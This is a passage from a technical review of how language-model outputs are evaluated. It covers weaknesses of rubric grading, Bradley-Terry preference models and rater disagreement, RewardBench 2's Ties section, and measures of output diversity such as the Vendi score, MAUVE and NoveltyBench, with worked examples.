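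The closest estimate of how many criteria are too narrow comes from Dixit and Hosseini, who asked five models to look for flaws in the physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional. For 55.9% of the criteria, most of the models gave the label "misaligned or rigid," which covers criteria that grade the wrong thing as well as those that are too strict. The models often disagreed about which criteria deserved the label, so the result is only weak evidence that more than half are faulty.

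In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on spreadsheets. A rubric that a model wrote from the task alone failed 2.6% of the outputs that the benchmark accepted and passed 42.6% of the wrong ones. When the model could also see an attempted solution and how the finished spreadsheet should differ from the original, these rates fell to 0% and 29.5%. But the benchmark accepts only spreadsheets that match one stored solution, so the 0% doesn't measure how often the rubric fails valid spreadsheets that differ from that solution. The researchers also had AI agents review disputed criteria in 19 tasks, and the agents found errors in the stored solution in 11 of them.

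None of these studies measured how often a rubric rejects a valid alternative. Doing so would require several experts to answer the same question, other experts to confirm that each answer is acceptable, and a grader to score each answer against a rubric based on a different expert's answer.

Some grading methods allow for more than one correct approach. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal exam grading, recommends a separate set of criteria for each accepted line of argument. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) pairs a fixed checklist with a looser rubric that can credit uncommon but correct methods, and tests keeping the higher of the two grades. Both approaches reduce false rejections, but keeping the higher grade also gives a bad answer two chances to pass.

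### Poor answers that a rubric passes

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured false acceptances more directly in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, planted one error in each and regraded them with the benchmark's own rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

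Adding an error to an answer most often left its score unchanged. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original answer scored higher than the version with the added error, counting a tie as half, so a grader that couldn't tell them apart would get 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics got 0.599. HealthBench Professional's rubrics, which average about two criteria per conversation instead of eleven, did little better than chance. Any errors already in the original answers wouldn't explain why adding another so often made no difference.

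Criteria catch a factual error only if whoever wrote them thought to check that fact. For example, an answer that recommends the right drug at a hundred times the safe dose would pass a rubric that checks only the choice of drug. In a separate test with pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check specific facts, and ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

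A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every error in principle, but the judge still has to find them, and searching for evidence helps. On 380 pairs with tied scores, a system that looked up each claim isolated the planted error 88.7% of the time and flagged it in 87.5% of those cases. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those claims were wrong.

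### What fixed criteria do to variety

In principle, a rubric can score answers without reducing their variety. The Mill Bridge rubric gives A and B the same score, so training on it doesn't push a model toward either. A rubric that lists both the closure and the ferries rewards the model for including both facts in every summary. The more specific facts a rubric requires, the more similar high-scoring answers must be in content, even if their wording differs. But a rubric also needs specific facts to be good at catching errors.

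*QUBRIC* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of this narrowing. It studied training in which 67% of a sample of criteria demanded specific facts. The model's answers grew 56% longer. The researchers inferred that it had memorized patterns of answers from training, based on scores and the text of the answers rather than on repeated samples from one prompt.

*RISE-RL* (2026), a training method that uses rubrics to guide what a model tries, includes a direct comparison of variety. A judge sees two sets of six responses to one creative-writing prompt and decides which set is more varied in things like wording, perspective and imagery. The judge is instructed not to require different plots or themes, so six stories with the same plot could still count as diverse.

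Gunjal and colleagues graded only one answer per HealthBench prompt, generated by always taking the most likely token, so their results can't settle the question.

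## Preference models trained on human comparisons

Developers train a preference model by having raters pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt. From many such choices, the model learns to give any output a single score, without anyone having to write down what makes an answer good. Researchers also call it a reward model, because developers often use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers can also use the scores for best-of-*N* sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

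### From choices to scores

The usual method, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *RewardBench 2*, relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two outputs have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater chooses the first is

P(first chosen) = exp(*r*₁)/(exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = sigmoid(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

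Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the model pays a penalty, or loss:

loss = ln(1 + exp(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen)))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points lower. Training changes the model step by step to reduce the average loss.

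These formulas use only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change neither the predictions nor the loss. A preference model can therefore rank answers, but its scores don't show which ones are acceptable. An answer that scores 4 may be the best of several bad ones.

### What a 60/40 split can mean

Suppose many raters compare output A, about the closure of Mill Bridge, with output B, about the free ferries. A share *p* of them choose A. If the model puts A ahead by a gap *d*, its average loss is

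−*p* ln(sigmoid(*d*)) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − sigmoid(*d*)).

The slope of this curve is sigmoid(*d*) − *p*, so the loss is lowest when sigmoid(*d*) equals *p*. Solving for the gap gives *d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A 50/50 split gives a gap of 0, and a 60/40 split gives ln 1.5, or 0.405.

A 60/40 split between A and B produces the same gap in fitted scores whatever caused it. Every rater might mildly prefer A and pick it six times out of ten. Or 60% of the raters might drive and always pick A, while the other 40% take the ferry and always pick B.

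A 60/40 split can also occur between a true answer and a false one. Output C, which has May instead of March, reads just as well as A. If one rater in five checks the article and picks A, and the rest choose at random, A gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the votes. The false summary then scores no lower than the valid one about ferries. If nobody checks, A and C get equal scores.

The Bradley-Terry formula can hold even when raters have fixed preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives it for raters who never change their minds and who judge each output by its quality plus a personal bias. The derivation works if all these biases are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with the same spread. In practice, a rater's biases are often correlated. For example, someone who likes one summary about ferries will probably like another.

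### Averaging people who disagree

Such shared tastes can reverse a ranking. For example, a third valid summary, output D, might read "Ferry rides will be free until March." The drivers, 60% of the raters, would rank the summaries A, B, D, with B above D because B at least mentions the repairs. The ferry passengers, the other 40%, would rank them B, D, A.

A now beats both B and D in 60% of comparisons, while B beats D every time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points ahead of A. These scores predict that 42% of people would choose A over B, although 60% do. Without D in the data, A would score higher than B.

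This happens because the fitted model ranks outputs by their average share of wins, which is 60% for A and 70% for B. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work showing that standard Bradley-Terry training applies the rule implicitly when raters have different, unrecorded reasons for their choices. The ranking of two valid answers can therefore depend on which other answers were in the training data.

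Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not reveal the groups. Suppose half the raters rank the summaries A, B, D and the other half D, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, as if everyone had chosen at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more outputs. In this example, the opposed groups would produce only two of the six possible rankings, while random choices would produce all six.

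*Diverging Preferences* (2024) proposes a preference model that gives each output a mean and a variance instead of a single number. Two answers could then have the same mean, but the one people disagree about would have a larger variance.

In theory, an ordinary preference model gives some indication of disagreement, because an evenly split pair should get a small gap between its two scores. The researchers tested this on two datasets by measuring how well small gaps identified disputed pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so small gaps did not indicate disagreement, even though the models predicted the preferred answer 65% to 68% of the time. The calculation in the previous section assumes that a model can fit the split on every pair, and real models evidently fall well short of that.

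A variance still doesn't explain why people disagree. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* makes this objection to distributional models and argues for making the context explicit. A model given that context could prefer A for a reader who drives and B for one who takes the ferry. But someone has to state the context or a model has to infer it, and many prompts give few clues.

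### Twenty-five ratings for every answer

Most preference datasets have too few raters per item to show whether a disagreement reflects a real split in opinion or chance. HelpSteer3, for example, has about three. Jiang and colleagues collected far more for the rating part of *Artificial Hivemind*. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they took one answer from each of 15 clusters of similar model outputs, so that the answers would differ. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. The researchers also made 10 pairs of answers per prompt and had 25 people compare each pair, with "similar" as one of five options, which added 12,500 judgments.

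They then compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score:

- **Language models:** 56 models, scored by how predictable each found the answer.
- **Preference models:** six models ranked near the top of an earlier benchmark.
- **Judges:** GPT-4o and Prometheus, a model trained for grading, each with two sets of instructions.

Across all 750 answers, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.361 for the language models, 0.330 for the preference models and 0.305 for the judges. Scoring answers by how predictable their text is worked at least as well as using models trained to predict human choices, perhaps because raters tend to like familiar text. Correlations for individual preference models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46.

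Jiang and colleagues' main claim is that preference models do worse when several answers are about equally good. The models' average correlation fell to 0.21 on the 598 answers left after the strictest filter removed those with unusually high or low average ratings. In the pairwise data, it fell from 0.20 on all 500 pairs to 0.09 on the 300 that people most often called similar.

They report a similar drop where raters disagreed. One measure of disagreement, entropy, is highest when the 25 ratings are spread evenly over the five possible scores. The preference models' correlation was 0.29 on the 120 answers with the highest entropy and 0.18 on the top 60. In the pairwise data, GPT-4o's correlation under its overall-quality instructions fell from 0.24 on all pairs to 0.03 on the most disputed 65%.

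The researchers suggest that models handle close or contested cases badly because they learn mainly from pairs with clear differences and agreed labels. This is plausible, but the correlations would probably have fallen anyway.

### Why a correlation can fall when the grader hasn't changed

Suppose a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If true quality has a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation between score and quality is *s*/√(*s*² + 1), which is 0.71 when *s* = 1 and 0.29 when *s* = 0.3. The correlation falls because the grader's errors stay the same size while the differences it has to detect get smaller, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

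Selecting answers of similar quality narrows the range of quality. Jiang and colleagues don't adjust for this when they compare each subset with the full set. They repeat the analysis with other ways of selecting similar answers, but those narrow the range too. Their checklist cites an appendix for significance tests, but that appendix contains only the correlations.

A rough calculation shows how much of the drop range restriction could explain. If narrowing reduces the standard deviation of quality to a fraction *u* of what it was, a correlation of *r* becomes

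*ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the average ratings of all 750 answers follow a bell curve, the strictest filter would keep 82% of them, close to the actual 80%, and *u* would be 0.69.

| Grader | All 750 answers | The 598 similar answers | Expected from the narrower range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six preference models, average | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
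| Llama 3.1 8B, predictability | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The narrower range accounts for most of the drop in the first two rows and all of it in the third. Its true effect may be larger, because the ratings seem to have had longer tails than a bell curve. A looser filter removed 19 answers, though it would have removed almost none if the ratings had followed a bell curve.

A stricter selection leads to the same conclusion. Keeping the most similar 40% of a bell curve leaves *u* at 0.30, which predicts a correlation of 0.10 for the preference models. Jiang and colleagues selected the most similar 40% from the whole pool in four ways and found correlations of 0.10 to 0.16.

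When the answers to each prompt were instead chosen to be similar, the preference models' correlations barely changed, at 0.28 to 0.33. Range restriction would predict this, because some prompts get higher ratings than others, so the combined set still covers a wide range of ratings even if the answers to any one prompt are close. The judges' correlations fell further, to between 0.21 and 0.24, which could reflect a real weakness or just the smaller loss of range.

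Choosing answers that raters disagreed about also narrows the range of average ratings. If 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average is 3, and an answer that averages 4.8 can't have divided its raters much. So the answers whose ratings have the highest entropy mostly have middling averages, which leaves a grader little difference to rank them by.

The results for disputed answers also depend heavily on the measure of disagreement. For the 60 most disputed answers, the preference models' correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.32 across six measures. When disagreement was measured as the share of raters outside the majority, the correlation on the 30 most disputed answers was 0.38, higher than on the full set. With only 30 answers, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.36 either way, so both the drops and the rise in correlation on the 30 most disputed answers are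 weak evidence.

The evidence doesn't show that preference models are especially bad at judging equally good answers, but that doesn't make them good. A correlation of 0.33 is weak, and some of it reflects differences between prompts, which don't matter when a model is choosing among answers to one prompt.

Researchers could separate the two explanations using the same ratings by measuring the size of the errors directly. They could convert each grader's scores to the human scale once, using all the answers, and then check whether its typical error is larger on the similar ones. If the error stays at 0.8 points while the correlation falls, the narrower range is responsible. If the error rises to 1.2 points, the grader is less accurate on similar answers.

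It would also help to split the 25 ratings of each answer randomly into two panels and compare the panels' averages. Agreement between people should also fall when answers are similar in quality, because even an average of many ratings contains some noise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, an average of 25 has an error of 0.24. Two independent panels of 25 would correlate at 0.86 when true quality has a standard deviation of 0.6, but at only 0.41 when it is 0.2. A weakness specific to the models would show up as a steeper drop for them than for the human panels.

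Jiang and colleagues start from the concern that preference models give very different scores to answers people value equally. Neither check fully tests for this. Correlation ignores the size of the gap between scores. If people rate two answers both 3.9, it matters for training whether the model's scores differ by 0.1 or by 3.

### Tests with several right answers

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 measures such gaps. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones. The exceptions are the 102 prompts in Ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones.

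The Ties score combines two requirements. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored right answers. Suppose a preference model gives red 5.0, green 4.2, violet 3.9 and brown, the only wrong answer, 3.5. It meets the first requirement because brown comes last. It fails the second because red is 1.1 points ahead of violet, while violet is only 0.4 ahead of brown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps predict that 75% of people would prefer red to violet, but only 60% would prefer violet to brown. Training a model on these scores would push it toward red more strongly than away from a wrong answer.

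Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 preference models, along with language models used as judges. The table shows some of the best overall, ordered by Ties score.

| Grader | Type | Average of six sections | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | Judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Allen Institute for AI, 70B | Preference model | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Preference model | 76.5 | 86.2 |
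| Skywork V2, 8B | Preference model | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8B | Preference model | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | Preference model | 74.7 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The best grader overall, Skywork V2 8B, was well behind the leaders on Ties. Within the Skywork V2 and Allen Institute families shown here, the larger model did better. Four of the six preference models in Jiang and colleagues' study also appear in RewardBench 2, where they scored between 82 and 86 on Ties. These models can usually treat equally correct answers alike when a question has a short list of correct answers, even though their scores correlated with people's ratings of open-ended answers at only 0.32 to 0.40.

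A preference model can score well on Ties and still consistently favor one correct answer. If brown had scored −2 in the example, the model would have passed even though it scored red 1.1 points above violet, and even a small gap can matter once another model trains on those scores for long enough. The Ties prompts are also much simpler than requests for advice or a summary, which have too many right answers to list, and fiction needs its own tests.

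A preference model's Ties score was less closely related than its scores on most other sections to how well it picked the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Malik and colleagues point out that those tests don't measure the skill Ties tests. The benchmark's overall score predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 preference models, but it was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Preference models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results in reinforcement learning, but some high-scoring ones did badly, especially those built on a different post-trained version of Llama than the model being trained.

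Researchers still use RewardBench 2, but sometimes without all of its categories. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists Ties among the six categories it covers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests a way of improving graders' written instructions, leaves out the Ties prompts because they don't fit its evaluation setup. Each of the remaining 1,763 cases has one preferred answer, so a grader could do well on all of them even if it scores some correct answers far above others, such as red above violet when asked for a color of the rainbow.

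## Measuring the diversity of a set of outputs

Developers measure output diversity by sampling a model several times on one prompt and scoring the set as a whole. Different scores can rank the same sets in opposite orders because they compare different features of the text. Four summaries of the Mill Bridge item illustrate this: output A (the closure), output B (the free ferries), output C (the wrong month) and a rewording of A, "Mill Bridge will shut for repairs until March."

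### Wording and claims

The simplest measure, distinct-*n*, is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. Output A and its rewording contain 15 two-word runs between them, of which 12 are different, so their distinct-2 is 12/15, or 0.80. Self-BLEU is the average of the outputs' BLEU scores, with each output scored using the others as references. A high self-BLEU means the outputs share a lot of wording.

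A third kind of measure compares claims. A classifier labels each pair of outputs by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither (a neutral pair). In a version Stasaski and Hearst proposed for dialogue in 2022, a contradiction adds 1 to the diversity score, an implication subtracts 1, and a neutral pair adds nothing.

| Pair | Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Contradiction score |
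|---|---|---|---|
| A and A reworded | 0.80 | 0.00 | −1 |
| A and B | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1 |

Self-BLEU scores the rewording as no more similar to A than a summary about ferries. Distinct-2 does a little better, but it falls as texts get longer, because long texts repeat common phrases. An adjusted version corrects for this by dividing by the number of different n-grams expected at that length.

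The contradiction score correctly treats the rewording as a repeat, but it is highest for A and C, which can't both be true. Contradiction is a useful sign of variety when the prompt asks for opinions, but between two summaries of one article it indicates an error. B adds nothing to the score, because free ferries neither follow from the closure nor conflict with it.

### Distance between meanings

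An embedding model represents a whole text as one vector, whereas BERTScore compares vectors for single tokens. The mean pairwise distance of a set of outputs is the average of 1 − cosine similarity between their embedding vectors, taken over all pairs. Unlike distinct-*n*, it can be low when the outputs are paraphrases that share few words.

Embedding similarity is less good at telling apart two answers on the same topic. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.54 for BLEU and 0.61 for matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model. It had no significant correlation with the ratings for form, which depended heavily on features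 such as whether both answers used lists. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

The mean distance between pairs also rises less with each new distinct answer, a problem Friedman and Dieng (2022) describe in *The Vendi Score*. Suppose a set contains *m* equally common answers with nothing in common. If the average includes each output's comparison with itself, the mean distance is 1 − 1/*m*. Going from one answer to two raises it from 0 to 0.5, but going from 10 to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

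### Counting different answers

A count of different answers is easier to interpret, but someone has to decide when two answers are different. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. They report its accuracy on the other 100 as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Their software then sorts a model's answers into groups:

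1. The first answer starts a group.
2. The classifier compares each new answer with one randomly chosen answer from each existing group.
3. The new answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

The metric distinct*ₖ* is the number of groups among *k* answers. Like pass@*k*, it depends on how many samples the evaluator draws. It also doesn't reflect how common each answer is, so nine copies of A and one of B get the same count as five of each.

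A count of different answers says nothing about whether they are good, so Zhang and colleagues also compute a utility score. They imagine a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, has a probability *p* of asking for another. A preference model rates the quality of each answer, *uᵢ*, from 1 to 10, and a repeated answer is worth nothing:

utility*ₖ* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*^*k*) × the sum of *p*^(*i* − 1) × *uᵢ* over the answers that are new

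With *p* set to 0.8, ten different answers of quality 8 have a utility of 8, while ten copies of one such answer have a utility of 1.79.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, and the researchers drew ten answers to each from 20 models, most released in 2024. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers per prompt and Claude 3 Opus 2.04. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, averaged the most, 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81. The far larger Llama 3.1 405B had fewer than half as many different answers and a utility of 3.39. Small models don't always have low utility, though. Gemma 2 2B averaged 5.66 different answers and had the highest utility of all, 4.63.

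Eight of the authors also answered 100 of the prompts. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the same Toyota. Telling a model to be original barely increased the variety of its answers. But when the researchers kept asking for a different answer in the same conversation, the three models they tested gave answers about as varied as those of the eight people. The models could produce the other answers, but rarely did so when each answer was sampled in a new conversation.

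### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score converts the similarity of every pair of outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, into an effective number of different outputs. This avoids a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers are the same. Effective numbers come from ecology, where a forest with ten species may have an effective number close to one if nearly all the trees are oaks.

For *n* outputs, the similarities form a table, or matrix, *K*, with *n* rows and *n* columns. The eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, written λ₁ to λ*ₙ*, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the role of the species' shares of the forest. The score is

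VS = exp(−the sum of λ*ᵢ* ln λ*ᵢ*).

For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the calculation is:

1. The matrix *K* has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 in the other two cells. Dividing by 2 gives 0.5 and 0.4.
2. The eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.
3. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325.
4. The score is exp(0.325) = 1.38.

Two identical outputs would score 1, and two with a similarity of 0 would score 2. Unlike mean distance, the score grows in proportion to the number of equally common and completely different answers, so 20 such answers score twice as much as 10.

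A set of nine identical outputs and one completely different output also has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 (the rest are zero), so it also scores 1.38. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a few similar answers from one dominant answer with a rare exception. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores, where the user sets how much rare items count by choosing a parameter called the order. For the same eigenvalues, order 0.1, which is sensitive to rare items, gives 1.90, and infinite order, which is the most sensitive to duplicates, gives 1/0.9, or 1.11.

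Any version of the score is only as good as the similarities used to compute it. Friedman and Dieng also say evaluators should use the score with a measure of quality, because any difference between outputs raises it.

### Comparing a model with human text

All the measures so far describe a set of outputs on its own. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares a model's distribution of text, *Q*, with the distribution of human text, *P*. It distinguishes between a model writing things that people wouldn't and failing to write things that people would.

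The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can measure two kinds of mismatch between the distribution of the model's text, *Q*, and that of human text, *P*. KL(*Q*|*P*) is the average of ln(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)) over texts *x* drawn from the model, and it is large when the model often writes text that is rare among people. KL(*P*|*Q*) is the average of ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over human texts, and it is large when the model rarely produces some of the text that people write.

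Suppose 60% of people summarize the Mill Bridge item by reporting the closure and 40% by reporting the ferries, while a model always reports the closure. KL(*Q*|*P*) is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. KL(*P*|*Q*) is infinite, because the model never mentions ferries. To avoid infinities, MAUVE compares each distribution with a mixture of the two. In an even mixture, 80% of the summaries report the closure, and the divergences from it are 0.22 for the model and 0.10 for people. Changing the mixture's proportions gives other pairs of divergences, which trace a curve. The MAUVE score is the area under a rescaled version of that curve, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions are the same.

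MAUVE works with samples because nobody can list every possible text. It embeds thousands of human and model texts, sorts them into clusters, and compares the share of human texts with the share of model texts in each cluster, so differences within a cluster don't affect the score. It also needs a large collection of human writing. In their tests on web pages, news and stories, Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generations per model, which came from many different openings. A model that always continued a given opening in the same way could still match the spread of human text across the whole collection, so a good MAUVE score doesn't guarantee varied answers to one prompt.

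### Why mistakes look like variety

Random strings of words would score very well on most diversity measures that don't use human text or check quality, because they repeat few phrases and their embeddings may be far apart. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder form of this with programs. A base model appeared more diverse than its post-trained versions when measured by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran.

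Their remedy is to count only good outputs. They gave models 108 programming tasks that specified the form of the input but not what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs were duplicates if they returned the same results throughout. The score is

effective diversity = (number of different valid programs)/(number of programs sampled).

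A model that writes 32 programs, of which 20 run and 8 of those behave differently, scores 8/32, or 0.25. Crashes add nothing.

Shypula and colleagues also define a version that averages over pairs, but the formula they print for programs reintroduces part of the problem by giving a pair the full score of 1 when one program works and the other crashes. Ten identical working programs would score 0, but five identical working programs and five crashes would score 25/45, or 0.56. The simple count gives both sets 0.1.

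One diversity score for stories multiplies each pair's difference (one minus their similarity) by the quality of both texts, so a story with a quality of 0 adds nothing. A language model rated quality and similarity from 0 to 1. Quality strongly affects the result. Two stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.32. Two stories with a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 score only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20, even though they differ much more.

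On these measures, models trained on preferences had higher effective diversity than models only fine-tuned on examples, for both programs and stories. The order was reversed on embedding distance for programs and on the judge's raw ratings of difference for stories. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more. Their effective diversity was higher because more of their outputs were good, which matters to someone who samples many times and discards the failures but doesn't mean their good answers were more varied.

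### The dispute over a baseline

The best-known evidence that language models give very similar answers comes from Jiang and colleagues, who measured embedding similarity. They sampled 50 answers per query from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight models on average.

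A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different prompts, whose similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher than that, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format, whoever wrote them.

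Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline: pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They took these pairs from answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They used a clustering program to separate the ideas for all 50 prompts, and for 15 of those prompts they also had a language model label the idea in each answer.

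| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

The corresponding figure in the original paper, for all pairs of answers to the same prompt, is 61.2%. That is two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains under the stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues got 61.2% with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and their figure was at least as high with ordinary sampling.

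The high floor distorts other measures that use these similarities. If ten answers express ten different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi score is 3.2 instead of 10.

The stricter baseline may still be too high, because both answers in each pair came from language models, which may share habits of phrasing that people don't. If they do, the floor for human answers would be lower than 0.7, and the similarity of the models' answers would exceed it by more.

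### One river and many small streams

The two groups also disagree about the most vivid example, models' metaphors about time. In the original version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reported that these metaphors "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers. Their evidence was a plot of the embeddings reduced to two dimensions.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, along with metaphors on eleven other topics. Two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings. Three clustering methods applied to far more dimensions always found more than two clusters. Across the 12 topics, one method found 22 to 41 clusters, another 6 to 17, and the third 4 to 23. On the original study's data, the same methods found 42, 5 and 4. The number of clusters depends so much on the method that it is a poor measure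 of how many ideas the outputs contain.

The labels are easier to interpret. A language model labeled each metaphor by what it compared time to. In the new data, 80.5% of the answers included a river, 18.4% a sculptor and 16.4% a pickpocket. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 answers from the original authors, 90.2% included a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. The original description was therefore wrong about the second cluster, but the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than two equal clusters would imply. Time was also an unusually favorable example for the original claim, because it was the least diverse of the 12 topics as measured by similarity within each model's answers.

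Even with labels, the result depends on what counts as an answer. The effective number of ideas, calculated from their shares in the same way as the Vendi score, was 6.23 in the new data. It fell to 1.86 when the researchers left out answers that offered several metaphors to choose from, most of which came from five of the models.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, after the critique appeared. They now describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" instead of two clusters, and say that answers to different prompts are "not a matched baseline". They also acknowledge that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation. Their abstract still reports a "pronounced" effect.

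The figure of eight models also lacks a baseline. If the models' answers never overlapped, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. If the answers did not depend on which model wrote them, about 22 of the 25 models would appear among those 50. Eight lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured the number for a group of varied writers.

### Shared meaning, different form

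Qiu and colleagues avoid relying on one number by comparing answers in 25 ways, including meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and standard openings. They sampled 18 models at least 30 times on each of 279 prompts. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model (*D*same), from different models (*D*different), and from random pairs drawn across all prompts (*D*random). They then combined the three:

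*N* = (*D*random − *D*different)/(*D*random − *D*same)

*N* is 1 when answers from two models are as close as two answers from one model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs. Embedding similarity gave the highest *N*, at 0.905. BLEU gave 0.341, the use of standard openings gave 0.115, and the use of standard closings gave 0.101. The models tended to express similar content in different words, and each had its own way of starting and finishing.

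The *N* of 0.905 needs caution because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts, a comparison Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. The embedding distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. If the reference distance were 0.3 instead of 0.895, *N* would be 0.62. A distance of 0.3 is roughly the distance between different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, but the two studies used different embedding models, so 0.62 is only an illustration. Qiu and colleagues use *N* to rank the measures and base their claims about trends on the raw distances.

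Those trends depend on the measure. The researchers compared 15 open models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. Answers from a single model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that did. Answers from different models moved 10% closer together by embedding distance but 9.6% further apart by sentence-level matching. Model size and design also changed over the period, so the figures don't show what caused the trends.

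### What a sound measurement needs

The main thing missing is a set of human answers to the same prompts. Models may favor the river because training has narrowed their outputs, or because people favor it too, as they have since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use the results. A usable collection would need some proof that people wrote the answers.

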